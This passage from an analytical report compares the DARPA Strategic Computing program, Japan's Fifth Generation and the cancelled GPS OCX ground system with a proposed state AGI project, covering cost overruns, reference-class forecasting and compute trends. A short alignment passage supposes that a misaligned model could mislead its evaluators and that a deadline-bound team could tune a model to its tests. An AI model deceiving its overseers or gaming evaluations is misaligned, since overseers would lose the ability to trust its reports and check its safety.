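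The vehicle passed its demonstrations but was still far from its goal, much as IBM passed the FAA's checkpoints with unfinished software. The Army never asked for the vehicle and did not take it over.

The Pilot's Associate had an Air Force sponsor and went well at first. In March 1988 a Lockheed-led team gave an impressive demonstration. DARPA, under political pressure to deliver products, then ordered the program to stop experimenting and prepare a system for an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to a more conservative design. Officials called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

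Naval battle management did best. DARPA's contractors installed a test version near the Pacific Fleet's operations center at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the staff received, and changed it in response to officers' complaints. By 1987 it could do ship-readiness work in 90 minutes that took the staff 15 hours. The Navy set the requirements and used the unfinished system daily, and planning by rules suited expert systems in a way driving did not. The plan for the headquarters called for five expert systems, but Roland and Shiman credit the whole naval effort with only two useful ones.

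A related system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* ran into a problem that a secret AGI project would share. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it neither had nor wanted security clearances. The Navy removed all classified data before returning the system for improvement, so the researchers had to guess what knowledge it contained and test it with invented facts.

### The cuts

The plan called for $150 million a year from 1986, but the program had about $104 million to spend that year and $102 million in 1987. A deficit-reduction law had forced cuts across the government, and because the Strategic Defense Initiative was exempt, other defense research lost more. DARPA had no reserve left to follow up new ideas, and some applications never got the parallel computers they were waiting for. The budget recovered to a peak of $132 million in 1988 and fell below $100 million by 1990.

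In late 1987, Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office. He reduced its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 because he thought the field had run out of ideas. If researchers lack the idea they need, he said, "you can't create it by a crash program". He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, which would fail however hard the rowers worked.

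Budget cuts hurt the program, and some insiders blame its failures on lack of money, but the two worst disappointments, vision and general-purpose expert systems, were already in trouble for technical reasons. DARPA had paid two companies to write an expert system that others could adapt to any subject. Each company combined many clever features but could not make them work together well enough to be useful. Schwartz's predecessor, Saul Amarel, believed strongly in the program, but he too had come to doubt that a general-purpose system was possible.

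Schwartz moved money to parallel computers, where research was progressing. Stephen Squires, who managed that work, gave small grants to many designs and larger ones only to those that proved themselves. Some of the designs became commercial machines, though Thinking Machines, which made the best known of them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. High-speed computing gradually replaced machine intelligence as DARPA's goal. The last annual report on Strategic Computing appeared in 1988, and the program ended in June 1993 without a formal explanation to Congress of what had become of its promises.

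### Why the schedules failed

Both governments chose a technical approach before anyone knew whether it would work. Japan's ICOT based all its work on logic programming, and DARPA relied on hand-written rules to make its three applications intelligent. Rules that worked in a small, well-defined task became unmanageable in a large one, and people could not write down most of what they know about seeing.

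DARPA's plan gave little attention to neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded. These programs learn from examples instead of following written rules. Carnegie Mellon, which had built its own test vehicles under the program, later used neural networks to drive a converted military truck on a highway at up to 62 miles an hour. Today's large AI models are also neural networks. The planners of 1983 could hardly have foreseen this, because computers were far too slow to show what such networks could do. But they could have known that the best approach was still uncertain and funded several, as Squires did with computer designs.

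Speech recognition shows that a schedule can work when researchers already have a suitable method. By the early 1980s, speech researchers had statistical methods that improved with more recordings and faster machines, and they met a target that had looked ambitious. Vision researchers also got faster machines but had no method that could use the extra speed to interpret images. Polaris could similarly keep its date because the weapons laboratories were improving warhead designs they already understood.

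### What the money bought

The programs look better as investments in people and tools. By the fall of 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped 120 students earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates. The program also expanded a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs made. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* calls the land vehicle the next major advance in outdoor robots, despite its cancellation. In Japan, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the Fifth Generation with training a generation of researchers in fields where the country had been weak. Ehud Shapiro, who designed ICOT's parallel language, was still extending that work in *GLP* (2026), which presents a logic programming language for AI.

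The most famous result is DART, a program that helped the American military plan the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART was valuable enough to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI, but they give no accounting, so the claim is hard to assess. DART supports Kahn's view more than Cooper's, because DARPA added it after experience had shown that expert systems were good at planning.

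Ordinary research grants might have bought much of this without the promises. Cooper would have replied that Congress would not have funded ordinary grants on that scale, and he was probably right. Roland and Shiman suspect the program was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", yet judge that it spent its money about as well as any government research program. This is a reasonable defense of a research fund, but it does little to justify a program meant to produce a particular machine by a particular date. It therefore fits the Genesis Mission, which does not promise AGI, better than the U.S.-China Commission's plan.

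DARPA later offered a prize for a race of driverless vehicles across the desert, which set a goal without choosing the method. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five did in 2005.

### Whether the lesson still holds

A state-led AGI project would start from a much stronger position than either program did. Since about 2020, developers have known that a large neural network's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as they add data and computing power. They have used this relationship, called a scaling law, to build far more capable models. A government could therefore schedule much of the work, especially the chips, data centers and power supply. Building a more capable model now looks more like speech recognition in the 1980s than like computer vision, and Schwartz's remark about rowing to the moon no longer applies.

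But the curve predicts errors on text, not when a model will be able to do a given job or whether the present method leads to AGI. If a better design appeared, a project that had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the old one might be in ICOT's position. The risk is smaller than it was for ICOT, because today's AI chips can run many kinds of neural network. It would still be greater for one merged project than for several competing labs, because competing labs can try different designs, while a merged project can change course only if its managers agree.

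Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, has no comparable curve. Developers can train a model to behave well in the situations they test and measure how often it does. Parnas's problem remains for situations they cannot test, and they lack a reliable way to supervise work too difficult for them to check. A crash program would need to solve both problems before it could safely rely on systems more capable than its staff. Any dates it set for solving them would rest on expert guesses, as DARPA's dates for vision did.

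Some researchers hope to have AI systems do alignment research, so that progress on it would also depend on computing power. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies heavily on this. AI systems could speed up the parts of the research that have clear tests, but people would still have to decide whether a proposed method works, and a capable misaligned model could mislead them.

A team with a deadline for demonstrating alignment and no method for achieving it could tune its model to the agreed tests, as Martin Marietta's engineers tuned their software to the test road. The vehicle's failure led only to a canceled project, but a government might use the model. Squires's practice of increasing support only as results came in would be a better guide. An AI project could set dates for its data centers but leave each model's release undated until safety research caught up. It might then have a finished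 system for months or years without being allowed to use it. A government racing China would find that very hard to accept.

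## The GPS ground control system, 2010 to 2026

In July 2025 the US Space Force accepted a new control system for the GPS satellites, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), from the contractor Raytheon, but did not yet trust it to command a satellite. Nine months later, after further tests, the Pentagon canceled it. By then OCX had cost about $6.27 billion, and its development contract was 16 years old. When that contract began in 2010, GAO had been publishing advice on how to start such programs for a decade, whereas SAGE's managers had few earlier software projects to learn from.

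### What OCX had to do

A GPS receiver works out its position from its distance to at least four satellites. The satellites depend on a control station in Colorado, which tracks their orbits and clocks and regularly updates the signals they broadcast. A serious fault in the station's software could therefore affect GPS users everywhere.

The Air Force, which ran GPS before the Space Force existed, was launching satellites with features that the old control system could not use, as GAO's *GPS* (2015) explains. OCX would command the old and new satellites together, turn on new civilian signals, and control M-code, a stronger, encrypted military signal that is harder to jam or fake. It also had to keep working under cyberattack, because ground stations are the most vulnerable part of a satellite system.

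The Air Force planned to receive OCX in blocks. Block 0, which it separated from Block 1 in 2012, would launch and check the new GPS III satellites. Block 1 would run the whole constellation, and Block 2 would complete M-code and add an international civilian signal.

### A contract before a design

The Air Force began carefully. In 2007 it paid Northrop Grumman and Raytheon about $160 million each to build competing prototypes, a step the FAA had largely skipped in the 1980s. But in February 2010 the Air Force hurried, choosing Raytheon and signing an $886 million contract before the Pentagon had formally approved the start of development and before anyone had reviewed a preliminary design. Officials thought that paying two companies was slowing the work. According to Raytheon, they also wanted OCX to keep pace with the GPS III satellites, which had been under contract since 2008.

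The design review took place in August 2011, after the program had spent more than $1 billion. Raytheon was writing the software in eight iterations, and the reviewers examined the two it had completed. For the other six, the company had assigned requirements only in broad terms. Iterations are supposed to let programmers learn from early versions, but Raytheon kept moving difficult work into later iterations. Raytheon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements changed between the review and mid-2012.

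The ground system was also developed concurrently with the satellites. In January 2012 the Air Force moved Block 0 earlier so that it would be ready for the first GPS III launch, then planned for May 2014. Raytheon had to reorganize its software plan two years into the work. Block 0 arrived in October 2017, three years after its first baseline date, but the satellite was also late and launched in December 2018, so Block 0 was still delivered more than a year before it was needed.

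### The baselines and the breach of 2016

The table shows forecasts of the program's cost and of when Block 1 would be ready to operate. The figures for 2012 to 2017 come from the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2016, 2018) and are not adjusted for inflation. The last row comes from GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024).

| Date of forecast | Estimated cost | Block 1 ready |
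|---|---|---|
| February 2010, contract | $886 million (contract only) | August 2015 |
| November 2012, first baseline | $3.41 billion | October 2016 |
| October 2015, second baseline | $3.96 billion | July 2019 |
| December 2015 | $4.19 billion | July 2021 |
| December 2017 | $6.06 billion | April 2022 |
| Early 2024 | $7.6 billion | April 2025 |

GAO's $7.6 billion figure is higher than the $6.27 billion the Space Force had counted by January 2026, probably because GAO included money the program had not yet spent.

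In December 2015, two months after the second baseline was set, the program manager reported a 24-month slip against it. Air Force cost analysts had assumed a slip of 47 months, but senior officials agreed on 24.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act sets thresholds for growth in the cost of each unit a program buys, which for a single system like OCX is the cost of the whole program. According to Inside Defense's *Navy's OASUW incurred Nunn-McCurdy breach in 2018*, growth of 15 to 25 percent over the current baseline, or 30 to 50 percent over the original one, is a lesser breach. Anything higher is a critical breach, and the secretary of defense must then cancel the program or certify, among other things, that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable.

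The secretary of the Air Force declared a critical cost breach in OCX on June 30, 2016. On October 12, the Pentagon certified the program to continue and rescinded its baselines, leaving it without a valid one until September 2018. By December 2016, the cost estimate, in 2012 dollars, was 33 percent above the second baseline and 52 percent above the first. Within a year of the certification, the estimate rose by another $665 million.

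The process forced officials to admit the overrun, but it did not give them a better forecast. It also required them to consider alternatives when the one that eventually emerged was still only a temporary measure. In February 2016, four months before the breach, the Air Force had hired Lockheed Martin to modify the old control system, but that work offered far less than OCX was supposed to.

Outside reviewers had warned of delays earlier. In February 2012 an independent team predicted that Block 1 would be 24 months late, but two months later the Air Force told its superiors that it would be 11 months late. In March 2013 the team expected Block 1 in 2018, but that September the Air Force still promised it for December 2016. In 2014 the Pentagon's testing office called the schedules for GPS "inaccurate, implausible, and incoherent." By early 2018 the program had been through 73 independent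 reviews. The program manager did not have to follow their advice, so more reviews alone could not make the official schedule realistic.

### The security requirements

The Air Force required OCX to meet all of the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules because of GPS's importance and the growing threat. Earlier programs had routinely obtained waivers from some of the rules, and Raytheon had planned its work assuming that OCX would too. Raytheon officials told GAO that they did not understand the extent of the requirement until as late as 2013, three years into the contract.

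Raytheon had used open-source software without first checking that it met the rules, and the Air Force discovered this only in an audit in August 2012. Raytheon answered that the contract did not say how thoroughly it had to scan such code, but its programmers still had to go back and remove the weaknesses. The Air Force's changes to the M-code specification in 2014 then affected the security design again.

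OCX also had to change hardware for security reasons. It used a line of computers that IBM sold to Lenovo, a Chinese company, and the government judged the risk unacceptable. Raytheon had to finish qualifying the software on the IBM machines while building a second version of the system on Hewlett-Packard machines.

A state AGI project would probably face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it would have to make the frontier labs' software meet much stricter security rules. If the contract did not specify how many of those rules the government would enforce, the project would risk the same misunderstanding that Raytheon and the Air Force had.

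### Paying for the defects

Raytheon had a cost-plus contract, and its fee depended partly on officials' judgment of its performance. When the Air Force reset the schedule in June 2014, it assumed that Raytheon would clear its software defects within six months. Instead, the company found new defects faster than it could fix the old ones. It put 100 to 180 more people than planned on repairs, which slowed later work. In July 2015 the backlog was still more than three times what the company had predicted in February.

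The government was paying for this repair work. That July, a review board listed five root causes of the program's trouble, including "a complex incentive structure", which the program office then rewrote. The Department of Defense's report does not give the fees Raytheon earned, so it is hard to tell how much they rewarded poor work. But even without the fees, Raytheon's mistakes brought it more business, because the government repaid its costs. At the end of 2017 the program manager expected the contract to cost $3.69 billion, more than four times its original value.

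A fixed price would not have been an easy remedy, because neither side knew in 2010 what the security rules would require, and the Air Force kept changing the requirements. Another of the five causes was rapid turnover among the government staff who had to judge Raytheon's work.

### From finished code to cancellation

According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* for December 2022, Raytheon completed software development for Blocks 1 and 2 in August 2019. It handed over the system almost six years later.

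In August 2022 Raytheon began a full rehearsal of its final factory test on the new computers. At first the system passed only about half the tests. The navigation software did not work properly with other parts, and the system was unstable. The rehearsal was supposed to take six weeks but took 14 months. Even so, the report for that December described OCX as "performing well" with risks typical of complex software.

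OCX met 82 percent of the requirements in the final test at the end of 2023, and a retest the next March raised that to 88 percent. GAO counted 292 critical deficiencies in April 2024, down from 308 in December 2022, and most now concerned hardware and network configuration. The Space Force had no spare time left in its schedule and planned to overlap the remaining tests, but it worried that it had too few satellite operators to do so.

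The Space Force took over OCX in July 2025 with problems from the factory tests unresolved. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) wrote in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* that it had too little data to judge whether the system worked. It also reported that the Space Force had postponed a trial in which OCX would control four satellites.

Colonel Stephen Hobbs, the commander responsible for GPS operations, said engineers found faults "across a broad range of capability areas" when they connected OCX to the rest of GPS (U.S. Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control*, 2026). He thought the faults would put existing military and civilian services at risk. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, ended the program on April 17, 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System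 Contract*). Raytheon's parent company, RTX, replied that it had delivered the system in 2025 and supported the Space Force afterward (Breaking Defense, *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*, 2026).

Block 0 was the exception. The Space Force had used it to launch six GPS III satellites by January 2023.

### The stopgap that won

GAO wrote in 2015 that the old control system, the Architecture Evolution Plan, could not run GPS III satellites or enable the modernized signals. Those limits were the argument for replacing it with OCX. Lockheed Martin then made two upgrades to the old system, which the Space Force received in 2020. Contingency Operations let it command GPS III satellites, and M-code Early Use let it provide the core of the military signal.

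These upgrades weakened the case for finishing OCX without changing OCX itself. Suppose a new system would be worth $3 billion more than the old one and would cost $2 billion to finish, so finishing it is worthwhile. If a few hundred million dollars of upgrades then gives the old system two-thirds of that added value, the same $2 billion buys only $1 billion of improvement. Money already spent on the new system doesn't affect either calculation. The Space Force would also still face the risk of moving a working satellite network to new software, but for a smaller gain.

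The old system was also cheaper to run. In its 2018 report, the Defense Department estimated that OCX would cost $204 million a year to operate in 2012 dollars, compared with $105 million for its predecessor. OCX had more code to maintain, more hardware and more elaborate security. Hobbs said his staff had compared the work left on OCX with what the current system could do and concluded that more investment in OCX was no longer the best choice.

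The stopgap upgrades probably also prolonged the OCX program. Because GPS kept working, no crisis forced a decision, and the program could slip for another six years after 2020. But without the upgrades, the Air Force might have had to put OCX into service with serious faults. The FAA's interim repairs in the 1990s had similarly made it easier for the agency to tolerate failure.

The cancellation also has drawbacks. In its last report before the decision, the testing office warned that delays to OCX were putting American and allied forces at risk because full M-code was not in use. The old system also lacks some of the cyber defenses that made OCX difficult to build. The testing office assessed the old system's defenses in March 2025 but planned to put the results in classified reports, so outsiders can't judge how much security the Space Force gave up.

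The temporary system, which the Air Force first fielded in 2007, is now set to stay in use for years. The Space Force gave Lockheed Martin a $105 million contract to prepare it for the next generation of satellites, GPS IIIF, and then two more orders worth $114 million (Jamison, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Lands $114M USSF Awards to Modernize GPS*). The Space Force plans to award a new contract in mid-2028 for maintaining and upgrading the system (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract*). This is apparently the "Spider" program, which is expected to start in 2029 (Aviation Week, *U.S. Space Force Plans New 'Spider' Program For GPS Ground Ops*).

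The frontier labs could be a state AGI project's equivalent of the old control system. If they kept improving their models outside the project, each release would reduce what the project could add. Aschenbrenner's plan avoids this by merging the labs into the project, but the government would then have no working alternative if the project failed.

### Reforms since 2019

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, argued in its 2019 study *Software Is Never Done* that the Pentagon should judge software by how quickly working code reaches users, and should keep improving it instead of buying it once. Congress and the Pentagon responded with the software acquisition pathway, a separate set of rules that took full effect in 2020. A program on this pathway must show within a year of first spending money that its software can do something useful in operation,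 and must deliver new functions at least once a year. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred pathway for all software development.

These rules only partly address what went wrong with OCX. Raytheon was already working in iterations, and it adopted modern development methods after the breach. The problem was that users got nothing to operate except Block 0. The program office even moved away from gradual delivery by merging Block 2 into Block 1, because its analysis showed that a single delivery would be cheaper and would spare GPS a second changeover. Both reasons were sensible, but the merger left the Space Force with the kind of "all or nothing" delivery that its acquisition chief blamed in 2026.

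The upgrades to the old system succeeded, and they came close to what the Board recommended. Lockheed Martin added a few functions at a time to software that operators already used every day. The first upgrade took about four years from contract to delivery, and in July 2025 the testing office stopped overseeing the system because its development had stabilized. The upgrades were easier than OCX because they did not require a new security design, and they worked in large part because the Air Force chose to ask for less.

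The average time to deliver a capability across the Pentagon has risen to more than 12 years, according to the news site MeriTalk's report on GAO's July 2026 assessment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department was using its fast route for prototypes more often, and suggested that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. In an earlier Department of Defense analysis, the median development time had fallen from 7.6 to 6.8 years, but programs were missing their planned dates by more because the plans had become more aggressive.

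The 12-year average is a poor test of the software reforms because it covers ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software, and many of those programs began long before 2019. Hegseth's order was only 16 months old when GAO published its report. The reforms have not visibly shortened the largest programs, and nobody has yet shown whether they shorten software projects.

Programs on the pathway also do not count as major defense acquisition programs, however much they cost, so they are exempt from the safeguards in the Nunn-McCurdy Act. If the Pentagon ran an AGI project this way, Congress would not get the automatic notice of a cost breach that it received about OCX in 2016.

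## Cost and delay: what the cases imply for an AGI project

The table compares the programs from the earlier sections. Costs are in the money of the year shown, without adjustment for inflation.

| Program | First estimate | Last estimate or total | Slip | Functions lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | $2 billion (1951), including far northern radars | $2.2 billion to $12 billion, depending on scope | About a year for the first program | Some tracking and interception functions | In service 1958–1983; useless against missiles |
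| Polaris | None comparable | None comparable | A few weeks against the crash date | A fifth of the range; many warheads were probably duds | On patrol in November 1960 |
| Safeguard | None comparable | About $6 billion | None, by the builder's account | Up to twelve sites became one | Closed within months |
| AAS | $2.5 billion (1983) | $7.3 billion (1994) | 7 to 9 years | Three of five components, and part of a fourth | Broken up in 1994 |
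| Fifth Generation | None comparable | ¥54 billion (1992) | None; ended after its ten years | Prolog's automatic search | No commercial machines |
| Strategic Computing | $150 million a year from 1986 | $102–132 million a year, 1986–1988 | Not measurable | Cross-country driving, general-purpose expert systems | Ended in 1993; speech target met |
| SDI | None comparable | About $30 billion spent | Not measurable | The whole defense | Closed in 1993 |
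| OCX | $3.4 billion (2012) | $7.6 billion (2024) | 8.5 years | Everything except launch control | Canceled in April 2026 |
| BNATCS | $31.5 billion (2025) | $62.6 billion (2026), with about $10 billion for terminals | None declared | None yet; the automation software has no date | Under way |

Only AAS and OCX have first and last estimates for roughly the same work. The SAGE totals cover different things, and the BNATCS figures are requests to Congress. US consumer prices rose about half between 1983 and 1994, and a little over a third between 2012 and 2024. After removing all of that inflation, the last estimate was about twice the first for AAS and about 1.6 times the first for OCX. The real growth was probably somewhat larger, because budget estimates usually allow for some inflation in advance.

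Polaris and Safeguard met their deadlines but delivered less than originally planned. The FAA and the Air Force kept nearly all their requirements for years and fell at least seven years behind. SAGE was a year late and lost some functions. This is a small number of programs, but the pattern makes sense, because a manager who cannot speed up the work can only move the deadline or cut requirements.

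### How typical these programs are

Historians and auditors write mostly about programs that went badly or famously well, so the table probably exaggerates the typical overrun. A well-known statistic shows how much such selection can mislead. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, reported that software projects overran their budgets by an average of 189 percent, and government reports repeated the figure for years. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that the firm had asked executives to share "failure stories". Three surveys from 1984 to 1992, all with published methods, had found average overruns of 33 or 34 percent.

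One remedy is to look at projects chosen for another reason. GAO followed twelve FAA modernization projects because of their size and importance. By 1993, as Li told a Senate subcommittee, they were on average five years behind the 1983 plan, and unit costs had risen by 11 to 444 percent in ten of them. AAS was the largest of the twelve but evidently not an exception, though the same agency ran all twelve.

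Another remedy is a large sample. SAGE's programming contractor, the System Development Corporation, tried this as early as 1966 with 169 finished programming projects. Its handbook, Nelson (1966), *Management Handbook for the Estimation of Computer Programming Costs*, calls underestimates "the rule rather than the exception". A team led by Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in megaprojects at Oxford, has since collected a much larger sample. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, covers 5,392 information technology (IT) projects that companies and American federal agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them.

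The median project cost what its managers had estimated. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because 495 projects, about 11 percent, cost more than double. (The paper puts 26.5 percent of projects in this group, but that share seems to count only projects that went over budget.) Beyond a doubling, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. With the exponent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured, a project that has already doubled in cost has this chance of exceeding x times its estimate:

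chance = (x / 2)^−1.3

That gives 41 percent for four times the estimate and 12 percent for ten times. The formula predicts that about one project in 80 across the whole sample would cost more than ten times its estimate, and the data contain rather more than that.

Averages from such data are unstable. The worst project in the sample was a small software customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. It alone raises the sample's average overrun by six percentage points. This helps explain why Flyvbjerg's published averages differ so much. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) reported an average overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 projects, with one in six averaging 200 percent. A later book, quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, reported that 18 percent of IT projects overran by more than half, with an average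 overrun of 447 percent among those projects. The more consistent finding is that most projects finish near budget while a minority far exceed it.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the minority results from overruns spreading between linked components. They simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components, of which half were independent and a few were linked to many others. In each project, one component overran at random and the overrun spread along the links. The simulated overruns followed a similar power law. This makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because the simulation assumed that an overrun passes at full strength to every linked component. The explanation does fit OCX, whose navigation software failed when engineers joined it to the other parts.

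Gaps in the sample probably make the results look too favorable. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, and firms that track their costs well may also control them better. The researchers also had to leave out canceled projects, so a program like OCX would not appear. The average project in the sample had an estimate of $6.6 million and the largest $594 million. The pattern was much the same for small, medium and large projects in the sample, but it may not hold for a program a thousand times larger.

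Researchers disagree about why costs rise. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want approval. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) rejects the method and conclusions of Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) finds that governments effectively commit themselves before anyone has properly assessed the costs. *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen, 2013) shows that overruns can arise even when estimates have no general bias. If ten honest bidders make random errors and the customer picks the lowest bid, the winner is likely to be the one who underestimated most.

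An AGI program would be exposed to all of these. Its sponsors would be competing for money and trying to beat China, and a plan that promised AGI in four years would have an advantage in Congress over one that promised it in ten.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting means predicting a project's cost or duration from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives Kahneman's own example. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished after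 eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, then finds how their costs and durations were distributed and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives officials percentages to add when they have no better data. For equipment and development projects, it recommends adding 10 to 200 percent to the capital cost and 10 to 54 percent to the duration. Officials start with the upper figures in early plans and reduce them as they deal with the risks, so the upper figures are not a worst case.

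Suppose the United States approves an AGI project that will cost $400 billion and run for four years, from January 2027 to the end of 2030, the year by which Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. The forecast depends on the class:

| Reference class | Cost | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own plan | $400 billion | End of 2030 |
| HM Treasury, lower figures | $440 billion | Spring 2031 |
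| HM Treasury, upper figures | $1.2 trillion | Early 2033 |
| Median public-sector IT project | $400 billion | End of 2031 |
| Average IT project | $720 billion | Not given |
| AAS, adjusted for inflation | About $780 billion | 2033 or 2034 |
| OCX, adjusted for inflation | About $650 billion | Early 2036 |

The public-sector row uses data from *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg 2013), which found that the typical government IT project met its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. The AAS and OCX rows apply each program's growth to the new plan. They show a bad outcome, not a likely one, and both programs ended before reaching even their final scheduled dates.

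A delay of one to two years is a reasonable middle estimate. The cost is much less certain, and any estimate depends on which reference class of past projects is chosen. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) states that reference-class forecasting does not apply to radically different designs. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports a similar doubt about rare, unprecedented megaprojects. Flyvbjerg concedes that unfamiliar technology makes the class harder to choose, though he thinks planners overrate how unusual their projects are.

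Governments can also reduce overruns. Norway has required outside review of its large investment projects since 2000, and *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* finds that only about a quarter of 96 projects under that system went over budget. The leaders of a crash program would be tempted to skip such a review to save months.

### How large a project could be

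In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of the research group Epoch AI considered an American program that pooled private computing power and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They estimated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

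Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. In the first, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on chips that improve by 30 percent a year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the second, they projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that one project got most of the American share, equivalent to 27 million H100 chips, which gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

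Three things have changed since July 2025. No project began, so the calculation no longer gives a date of the end of 2027. Private spending has exceeded the imagined budget. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, about four times Apollo's as a share of GDP. Finally, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the fourfold rate Berg and Ho assumed.

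That last change shrinks the lead. The largest known run in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fourfold growth, the industry would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029, two years after the imagined project. At fivefold growth, it would get there in spring 2029, leaving a lead of about 15 months.

Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's computing power under one organization would give it four or five times as much as the largest project has, a gain worth about a year of progress. Pooling existing chips would require no new money, but a government can do it only once.

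### Construction, procurement and research

An AGI project would consist of several kinds of work, and they would not all run late for the same reasons.

Construction is the easiest part of an AGI project to forecast. Epoch AI finds that in about two years companies can build a gigawatt data center, which uses as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Berg and Ho think the 7.4 gigawatts needed for their training run would be manageable, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could put its own orders first, as it did for Polaris. A Lowy Institute review of Flyvbjerg's work lists solar, wind, gas and coal plants and power lines among the projects least prone to extreme overruns, and IT, defense and nuclear power among the most prone.

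The closest case is the FAA's quick replacement of copper lines, but the comparison holds only if the data centers are ordinary buildings. HM Treasury's upper allowance for delay is 4 percent for standard buildings and 39 percent for unusual ones, or about one month versus nine on a two-year data center. Harris and Harris want buildings hardened against foreign intelligence services, which would count as unusual.

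Procurement covers the chips, the contracts with the labs and the work of joining their systems. Chips are a standard product, so the main risk in buying them is supply. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan could cut off supply and that a huge order would raise prices. Joining the labs' software under government security rules is a larger risk, as OCX showed. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the frontier labs would need to meet comparable rules.

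Research is the hardest work to schedule, as Strategic Computing showed. Even scaling up a known method takes time, and more money cannot easily shorten that time. Before a very large training run, engineers do smaller ones to find problems, and each must wait for the results of the last. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI expected. A run 500 times larger than any before it would need several of these smaller runs first.

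### What a late delivery costs

In most of the cases, a late system was still worth roughly what it would have been worth on time. Controllers could have used the FAA's workstations in 1998 as well as in 1994. AI moves too fast for that. If the computation used to train the leading models multiplies by g each year, a project with a fixed target that arrives s years late will be behind the frontier by a factor of

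g^s

At fourfold annual growth, a three-year delay leaves the project behind by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. At the current rate of five, the factor is 125. Epoch AI's likely range for g is four to six, which gives factors of 64 to 216. HM Treasury's upper figure for schedule slip, 54 percent, would add a little over two years to a four-year plan and leave the project behind by a factor of about 32 at fivefold growth.

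A model trained with 125 times less computation is not 125 times less capable, because each further multiplication of computing power brings a limited improvement. The calculation also leaves out better training methods, which would put an old design further behind. Growth in the largest training runs may also slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year, compared with 5 times for those runs. The leading labs have made up the difference by taking a growing share of the chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. If training runs grew by only 2.5 times a year, a project that slipped three years would be behind by a factor of about 16 in computation.

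Even so, an ordinary delay would use up most of the advantage of about two years that Berg and Ho found for a national project. Labs still working outside the project would probably overtake it. If the government had merged those labs into the project, foreign competitors might overtake it instead.

The project's managers could instead keep raising the target to match the frontier, but they would risk the rework that changing requirements caused on AAS and OCX. It would be safer to plan a series of models, each useful on its own, and to order the chips for each as late as possible.

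### ITER and CERN

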